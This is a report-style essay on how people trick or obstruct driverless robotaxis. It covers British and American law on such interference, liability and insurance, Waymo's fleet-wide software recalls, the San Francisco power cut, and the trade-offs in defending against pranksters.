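The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* created that offence, with a maximum sentence of 14 years. It was still not in force in May 2026. Prosecutors will have to prove that the defendant committed the section 22A offence, that this made a self-driving vehicle commit a traffic infraction, and that the infraction killed or seriously injured another person.

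The middle step makes the offence narrower than the commissions' proposal. The offence covers tricks that fool a car's perception better than tricks that exploit its caution. If somebody disguises a stop sign and a driverless car runs through the junction into a cyclist, the car has probably committed an infraction. But if somebody jumps out in front of the car, it brakes properly and a motorcyclist dies running into the back of it, the car has probably done nothing wrong. Prosecutors would then have to charge the older offence or manslaughter. No court has tested this reading.

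The new offence doesn't extend to Scotland. Prosecutors there can charge culpable and reckless conduct, or culpable homicide if somebody dies, and the commissions saw no need to change either offence.

It was already an offence to tamper with a vehicle's brakes or "other part of its mechanism", but it was unclear whether that included sensors and software. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* also extends "mechanism" to equipment that helps control the vehicle without a person inside doing so, and to that equipment's software. This change has been in force since January 1, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force*. A man who tried to cover a robotaxi's sensors, as one did in San Francisco in 2024, might therefore be guilty in Britain even if he damaged nothing and the car was empty.

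### American states regulate the companies

American state laws written specifically for people who interfere with driverless cars are hard to find, though one may well exist. The recent state laws that have drawn the most attention deal with the companies instead.

Some San Francisco residents had complained that the police couldn't ticket a car with nobody in it. California's Assembly Bill 1777 now lets officers cite the manufacturer for a driverless car's traffic violations (Asperin, 2026, *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'*). The state will also penalise companies whose cars block emergency crews for more than 30 minutes (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*).

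A company could conceivably face that penalty because a stranger put a cone in front of its car, unless officials accepted the prank as an excuse. Thirty minutes should usually be enough for staff to arrive and remove a cone, since San Francisco's protesters said a team could reach them within ten. But it might not be if somebody stranded many cars at once.

California enacted another driverless-car law on September 30, according to CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026). A California State Assembly analysis, apparently of the same bill, describes training for police officers in how to take manual control of the cars. Trained officers might be able to move a trapped robotaxi without waiting for the company. Breaking the bill's rules would not be a crime, but city and county lawyers could sue for penalties of up to $5,000 or $10,000 per violation.

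The City of Austin's *Autonomous Vehicles* explains that Texas cities can't regulate self-driving cars, but the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles can suspend or revoke a company's authorisation. Austin does publish incidents that residents and city departments report. The limit on cities' powers presumably makes little difference to the man who kept jumping in front of a Cybercab in Austin, because ordinary criminal law applies to him whether or not the car has a driver.

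### Who pays when somebody gets hurt?

Suppose somebody alters a sign, and a driverless car misreads it and injures a cyclist. The prankster should have to pay, because he acted deliberately and anyone could have foreseen the harm. But he may have run off or have no money, and insurers often refuse to cover deliberate acts, so the cyclist will want to claim from someone else as well.

If a human was driving, the cyclist generally has to show that the driver was careless. A driver probably wasn't careless if the trick would have fooled any careful person, so the cyclist might only be able to sue the prankster. The police could also investigate the driver for bad driving, and the deception would be part of the driver's defence.

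A driverless car has no driver to accuse of carelessness. In the United States, the cyclist could argue that the operator should have dealt with a known weakness, or that the maker sold a defective product. The cyclist could make both arguments against Waymo, which runs its fleet and develops the software. The rules vary by state, and courts have had little chance to apply them to a trick like this.

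The company's defence would probably depend largely on the trick. If any human driver would have read the altered sign correctly, the company can hardly argue that the deception was too good. The car's stored map could also count against the company. If somebody had removed a stop sign that was still on the map, a lawyer might well ask why the car didn't stop.

A 2018 law in Britain makes it simpler for victims to get compensation. The insurer of a self-driving vehicle must generally pay for any damage the vehicle causes while driving itself, so the victim doesn't have to find the prankster or prove that the software was defective. The insurer can then try to recover the money from anyone else who is liable, such as the prankster or the producer. The Law Commissions thought this was "good enough for now", but noted that victims of an uninsured automated vehicle would be worse off than victims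 of an ordinary uninsured car, and asked the government to fix that.

They also recommended keeping data for 39 months on where the car was and whether it was driving itself. The data would help the cyclist claim from the insurer, but the insurer would probably need video to prove that somebody had tricked the car.

The British scheme covers damage that the automated vehicle causes. If a robotaxi correctly stops for a prankster and another car hits it from behind, the other car's driver is more likely to be liable, as with any rear-end crash. That driver's insurer might then claim against the prankster.

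Under section 47 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a person at the wheel of an authorised car that is driving itself is generally not criminally liable for how it drives. But using such a car when its condition makes this obviously dangerous is a separate offence. An owner who noticed that somebody had painted over the sensors and then switched on the self-driving system could be guilty of it. If someone died, the owner's maximum sentence would be life. The maximum for the new interference offence is 14 years, although the person who painted the sensors could also be charged with manslaughter.

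### When the prankster is a teenager

A teenager who tricks a car can commit the same offences as an adult. Age mainly affects which court hears the case, the punishment, and whether the public learns the defendant's name. The three young men in the Colorado rock-throwing case were 18, so they faced adult courts and sentences. A 15-year-old's case would normally start in juvenile court, which puts more weight on rehabilitation, though American states can try some teenagers as adults for the most serious crimes.

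The Dorset case suggests that a defendant's youth doesn't make a danger any less obvious in law. The High Court asked what a reasonable bystander would have thought, rather than a reasonable 16-year-old. The boy's age mattered more when the judge weighed the evidence. The boy had admitted to the police that moving the sign was dangerous, but the judge gave this little weight because the boy was only 16, an officer had questioned him persistently, and he already knew that two women had died. The court also banned anyone from publishing his name.

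Most teenage pranks will never get that far. When Waymo reported two 15-year-olds for drinking and shooting a toy gun in one of its cars, the San Mateo police addressed their public post to parents, according to 404 Media's *Cops Say Waymo Snitched on Teens for Allegedly Drinking*. Many American states make parents liable for damage that their children do on purpose, usually up to a fixed limit, so a family could receive a bill for a prank that no prosecutor would take to court.

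## Does a trick that works on one car work on all, and can it be fixed?

A trick that works on one robotaxi will probably work on the rest of its fleet, because the cars run much the same software. For the same reason, the company can fix all of them at once, which nobody can do for human drivers. Waymo has installed a fix in more than 3,000 cars in under two weeks. Finding a fix that works takes longer, though, and similar mistakes continued after two of Waymo's recent fixes. Tricks that exploit the cars' caution are harder to fix, because the car is already doing what it should when it stops.

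### One driver in thousands of cars

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a misleading sign would fool one human driver in 100. If 100 people drive past, it will fool about one of them. Now suppose there is one chance in 100 that a fleet's software has a flaw that makes it misread the sign. If 100 of the fleet's cars drive past, the sign will most likely fool none of them, but it could fool all 100. The average is one in both cases, and the difference lies in how far the result can stray from it:

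$$\text{variance} = n\,p\,(1-p)\,\bigl[1 + (n-1)\rho\bigr]$$

Here $n$ is the number of drivers, $p$ is each driver's chance of being wrong, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their mistakes, which is 0 if the mistakes are unrelated and 1 if all the drivers go wrong together. With 100 drivers, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, the variance is 0.99 when $\rho = 0$ and 99 when $\rho = 1$. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, rises from about one driver to about ten.

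Real drivers fall between these extremes. People share many weaknesses, and nearly anyone who didn't know the road could have driven past the missing stop sign in Florida. Cars in a fleet encounter the same sign at different distances and in different light, and another company's cars may not share the flaw. The altered signs that fooled one of four commercially available cars never fooled the other three.

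People also learn from tricks, as drivers in the Phoenix area did once they realised the fake speed bumps were flat. But each driver has to learn separately. Nobody can update all drivers at once to remove their startle response, so road authorities mostly work around human weaknesses with better roads and safer cars.

The best-documented flaw shared by a whole fleet did not involve a prank. Waymo's cars have a feature that keeps them from holding up buses. In August 2025 the company released software with a new way of predicting what other road users would do, and by mid-September most of the fleet had it. With this software, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly classify itself as blocking the bus and drive off while the bus's red lights were still flashing. All 3,067 driverless cars had the flaw, according to Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

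Waymo traced the first known case to September 22. On October 30 it decided to send out a correction ahead of the normal schedule, and by November 17, eight weeks after the first case, it had installed the correction in every car. The company knew of 12 traffic citations for the fault and no collisions.

It is doubtful whether the correction was enough. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), NHTSA began investigating whether it had worked in November 2026, because most of the school-bus incidents the regulator had counted happened after the correction. In Austin, where the school district documented 19 violations, one car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), Waymo says it has had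 no citations since March. NHTSA also wants to find out whether the later incidents had a different cause.

### Fifty taxis to a dead end

In July 2025, Riley Walz, a software engineer, gathered 50 people on a long dead-end street in San Francisco at dusk, and they each ordered a Waymo at the same time. Nobody got in. According to Walz's posts, quoted in *Road to nowhere* (Bedigan, 2025), the cars left after about ten minutes and Waymo charged each person a $5 no-show fee. Waymo eventually stopped offering rides within two blocks until the morning.

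Walz called the prank the first "WAYMO DDOS", after the distributed denial-of-service attack, in which many computers overwhelm a website with requests. In *A San Francisco 'tech prankster' got 50 Waymos ordered onto the same street*, Hong (2026) treats the prank as a sign of weak cybersecurity and quotes Louay Abdelkader of the software company QNX, who compares today's robotaxis to cars from before airbags were standard. California already requires companies to show that they can monitor and update their fleets safely, and a United Nations regulation makes carmakers in many countries maintain a certified system for managing cyber risks.

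But the 50 people used the app as any customer would, so stronger protection against hackers wouldn't have stopped them. Walz's own comparison, to the end of a big concert, seems more accurate.

Hong writes that the prank created a pileup, but Walz says the three or four human drivers who came along laughed and drove around the cars. Walz had a reason to play down the trouble. SFist (2025) reports that Waymo's parent company had not commented, and there seems to be no independent count of the cars or measure of the delay.

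The prank relied on one company dispatching all the cars, which also made it easy to stop. Waymo ended it with a single decision for the whole fleet, but that left other people within two blocks unable to get a Waymo that night.

### When the lights went out

The power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025 did far more damage than Walz's prank, though nobody was trying to trick the cars. An emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline while the cars' requests for confirmation at dark intersections piled up, according to KQED's report on a city hearing about the failure, *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, according to the county's transport authority, SFCTA. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused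 the power cut.

SFCTA says more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but Waymo had only about 1,000 in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The Voice of San Francisco reports almost 1,600 stoppages, which makes more sense because some cars could have stalled more than once. The cars crossed about 7,000 dark signals, so there was very roughly one stoppage for every four or five crossings. Staff, tow trucks or emergency crews had to retrieve cars 62 or 63 times.

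Any one of these requests for help would have been harmless on a normal day. A human driver who is unsure at a dark intersection hesitates and then decides alone, but Waymo's cars were all waiting for the same small group of people. That group can keep up only if the cars need help at different times, and the power cut made them need it at the same time.

Smith suspects that robotaxi companies also lack good systems for sorting requests when too many arrive. To clear a jam of robotaxis, staff may have to free certain cars first, which is difficult if the software treats every car as independent. InsideEVs describes a much smaller jam in San Francisco, where three Waymos got stuck blocking one another.

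In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo explained that the confirmation checks dated from its early days and had worked in smaller outages. The company was now giving all its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively". At the hearing, Waymo's representatives said they had also improved staffing for major incidents, but they couldn't say how many people they had added. They wouldn't commit to connecting the cars to the city's alerts about areas to avoid.

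### A recall without a garage

When a carmaker recalls an ordinary car, its owner usually has to take it to a garage, and some never do. Waymo owns its cars and can change their software remotely, so its recalls can reach every car. This still takes time, as it did in the June 2026 recall of 3,871 robotaxis.

In April, six Waymos in Phoenix drove past signs closing freeway ramps and into planned roadworks, according to Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The company restricted freeway driving until it had made the cars better at recognising closures. Then on May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo said the software had either failed to recognise the roadworks or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards.

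| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| April 11 | First of the six cars in Phoenix enters the roadworks |
| April 20 | A safety committee starts reviewing the Phoenix cases |
| May 18 | Seven cars enter closed lanes in the Bay Area |
| May 19 | The committee restricts freeway driving again |
| June 8 | Waymo's safety board decides on a recall |
| June 16 | Waymo starts installing new software |
| June 25 | Cars begin returning to freeways |
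| June 29 | Every driverless car has the new software |

The whole process took 79 days, but installation took only 13 of them. Waymo spent most of the time working out what was wrong and preparing a correction. In the meantime, it could protect people by keeping the cars off freeways, which was itself a quick correction for the whole fleet. Similarly, after cars drove into flooded streets, Waymo tightened the limits on driving in bad weather and updated the cars' maps while it worked on a proper remedy, according to NHTSA (2026).

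The June software made the cars better at recognising freeway roadworks, gave roadworks priority over other freeway hazards and slowed cars that might be in them. But *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and another three on November 9. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in these 11 incidents. That is slightly fewer than the 13 cars in April and May, but nobody outside Waymo can tell whether the correction helped without knowing how far the cars drove on freeways in each period.

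California then banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and the company stopped using freeways nationwide. On November 19 it filed a new recall covering all 4,488 of its cars, but it still had no permanent fix at the end of the month.

Waymo filed a second recall the same day. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a car was following a police officer's directions at an intersection when something briefly blocked its view of the officer, and there was a collision. The company had finished updating the fleet on November 6, nearly two weeks before filing the recall. So a recall notice can come after a problem has been fixed, or long before anyone knows how to fix it.

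There seems to be no published timeline for fixing a weakness that a prankster found. A video of a new trick can spread in a day, but the recalls suggest that a fix would take weeks or months unless the company could avoid the situation, as it did with freeways and the dead-end street.

### Other defences

Comparing sensors is the most obvious protection against perception tricks, but the company has to decide what the car does when they disagree. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a camera and a lidar each miss one real person in 1,000 and detect a person who isn't there in one empty scene out of 1,000. If their mistakes are unrelated, the two possible rules give very different results.

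| Rule | Real people missed | Needless braking in empty scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Brake if either sensor detects someone | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 2 in 1,000 |
| Brake only if both do | About 2 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The second rule would nearly eliminate phantom pedestrians, but it would be unacceptable on a street with real pedestrians. Actual software weighs the evidence in subtler ways, and sens' errors are partly related, since heavy rain can affect several sensors at once. Still, any company that wants fewer needless stops faces some version of this choice. Better sensors improve both columns, though the painted-wall tests are only weak evidence that this holds for deliberate tricks. No robotaxi company seems to have published how many tricks its cross-checks catch.

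Stored maps are the other cross-check, but they help less with roadworks than with permanent signs. Waymo's June changes included a better way to identify planned closures in advance.

A car can also check whether a scene makes sense over time. A stop sign that was there a second ago is probably still there, and an officer's signal still applies when a truck hides the officer. This defence has the clearest measured benefit, since altered signs looked far less effective once researchers accounted for cars that keep a detected sign in memory. However, the researchers calculated this for driver-assistance cars and did not test it on robotaxis.

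Remote assistance can deal with scenes that the software can't interpret, at least while few cars need it. The June changes gave Waymo's staff more ways to help a car that had entered freeway roadworks. The power cut showed that cars also need to request help less often. Waymo doesn't appear to publish how quickly its staff respond or how often their advice gets a car moving.

Riders have a support line, and staff can call the police, but Waymo won't move a car away from people standing next to it. Sherman Watson found this out when two men trapped his Waymo in San Francisco. Waymo says it has cut the emergency calls it makes about passengers by more than half, according to SFist. Some of those calls were about riders who had fallen asleep, so the drop isn't evidence that trapped riders get help sooner. Data on how long trapped riders wait would be more useful.

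Recordings can help the police if the company hands them over, and they also help engineers. Waymo found its first school-bus case through its own monitoring, without a police citation, and could then look for others.

### Hiding the fact that nobody is driving

People can't pick on a self-driving car if they don't know it is one. In 2016 Volvo planned to leave its first self-driving cars unmarked. According to an Observer headline cited in *Defense Against the Dark Cars*, this was so that other drivers wouldn't "try to bully them".

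Some indirect evidence supports the idea. In the virtual pizza delivery experiment, people were much more willing to step out in front of automated cars, which they knew would stop. If they hadn't been able to tell which cars were automated, they would presumably have had to be cautious around all of them. But the experiment didn't include unmarked cars, and nobody seems to have measured the benefit on a real street.

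Volvo's idea also suits a car with someone in the driver's seat better than a robotaxi. An empty seat is easy to notice, a Waymo's sensors stick out from its body, and passengers need to recognise the car they ordered.

Other companies have done the opposite. Waymo has tried a roof display that communicates with people outside, and Mercedes-Benz has approval for turquoise lights that show when a car is driving itself. *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles* (Tran, Dey and Tomitsch, 2026) reviewed 620 publications on such signals and found no agreement about whether cars need them. Virtual-reality studies tend to find clear benefits, while tests with physical prototypes give more mixed results. Most publicly documented driverless cars in China seem to operate without special signals.

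Pedestrians mostly judge a car by whether it slows down. Tran and colleagues report that early trials found much the same with cars that seemed to drive themselves but had hidden drivers. A signal that the car has detected a pedestrian could reassure a cautious person at a crosswalk, but it might also reassure someone who wants to make the car stop. The review also mentions that people may come to rely on these signals too much.

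### Should a car stop for a suspected prankster?

A 2019 patent application, also cited in *Defense Against the Dark Cars*, covers a system for detecting when people bully a self-driving car. Even if such a system works fairly well, detecting bullying might still be a bad reason for the car not to brake.

Suppose 1,000 people step in front of a fleet's cars, ten of them as a prank. A system for detecting pranksters flags nine of the ten, but it also wrongly flags 2% of the other 990, or about 20 people. Roughly two thirds of the 29 people flagged are therefore innocent, and may have been running for a bus or stumbled off the kerb. If the cars braked later for anyone flagged, they would endanger about 20 innocent people to save time on nine pranksters.

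Outside a bar at closing time, however, if most people who step in front of cars do it for fun, nearly all of the people the detector flags might be pranksters. The car should still stop, because hitting a prankster is far worse than losing a minute. The detector's accuracy therefore matters less than it seems. Even a perfect detector could justify only responses that don't put anyone at greater risk, such as alerting staff, reassuring the rider or sending the next car down another street.

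The case for tolerating some nuisance is that most needless stops do little harm and a death can't be undone. Pranks also seem rare compared with ordinary trips, although only the companies could confirm that. Another reason is that software can be dangerous if it gives too much priority to avoiding delays to others. Waymo's cars moved off beside school buses because the software had wrongly determined that the cars were in the way. The correction prioritized staying still.

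But a stopped car can be a serious problem. A stranger can frighten a rider for as long as he likes, and the ambulance in San Francisco was delayed 40 minutes by a car that no prankster had interfered with. Because the cars in a fleet behave alike, anyone who learns that one of them gives way knows that thousands of others do too. Pushing back can also work, as it did in Cooper and colleagues' online game, where the car punished bullies. If a company tolerates all such behavior, the public may also stop accepting its cars.

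These arguments mostly concern different moments, so they conflict less than they seem to. A car can be assertive about taking its turn at a junction, or about leaving once the road is clear, and still brake just as readily for a person. Waymo's changes after the power cut were of this kind, since a car with information that the lights are out doesn't need to wait for permission to treat the intersection as a four-way stop. The June correction, by contrast, made cars more cautious by slowing them down when they might be in roadworks. That gives protesters with cones no reason to stop, but road workers need the protection.

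When somebody is actually in front of the car, the case for tolerating the trick is much stronger. Companies have more room to improve what happens after the car stops, by getting it out of the road and answering calls sooner. From July 1, 2026, California law was due to require companies to connect emergency crews to a human operator within 30 seconds. If Waymo had done so on the night of the power cut, it would have saved the dispatcher more than 52 minutes without making any car brake later for a pedestrian.
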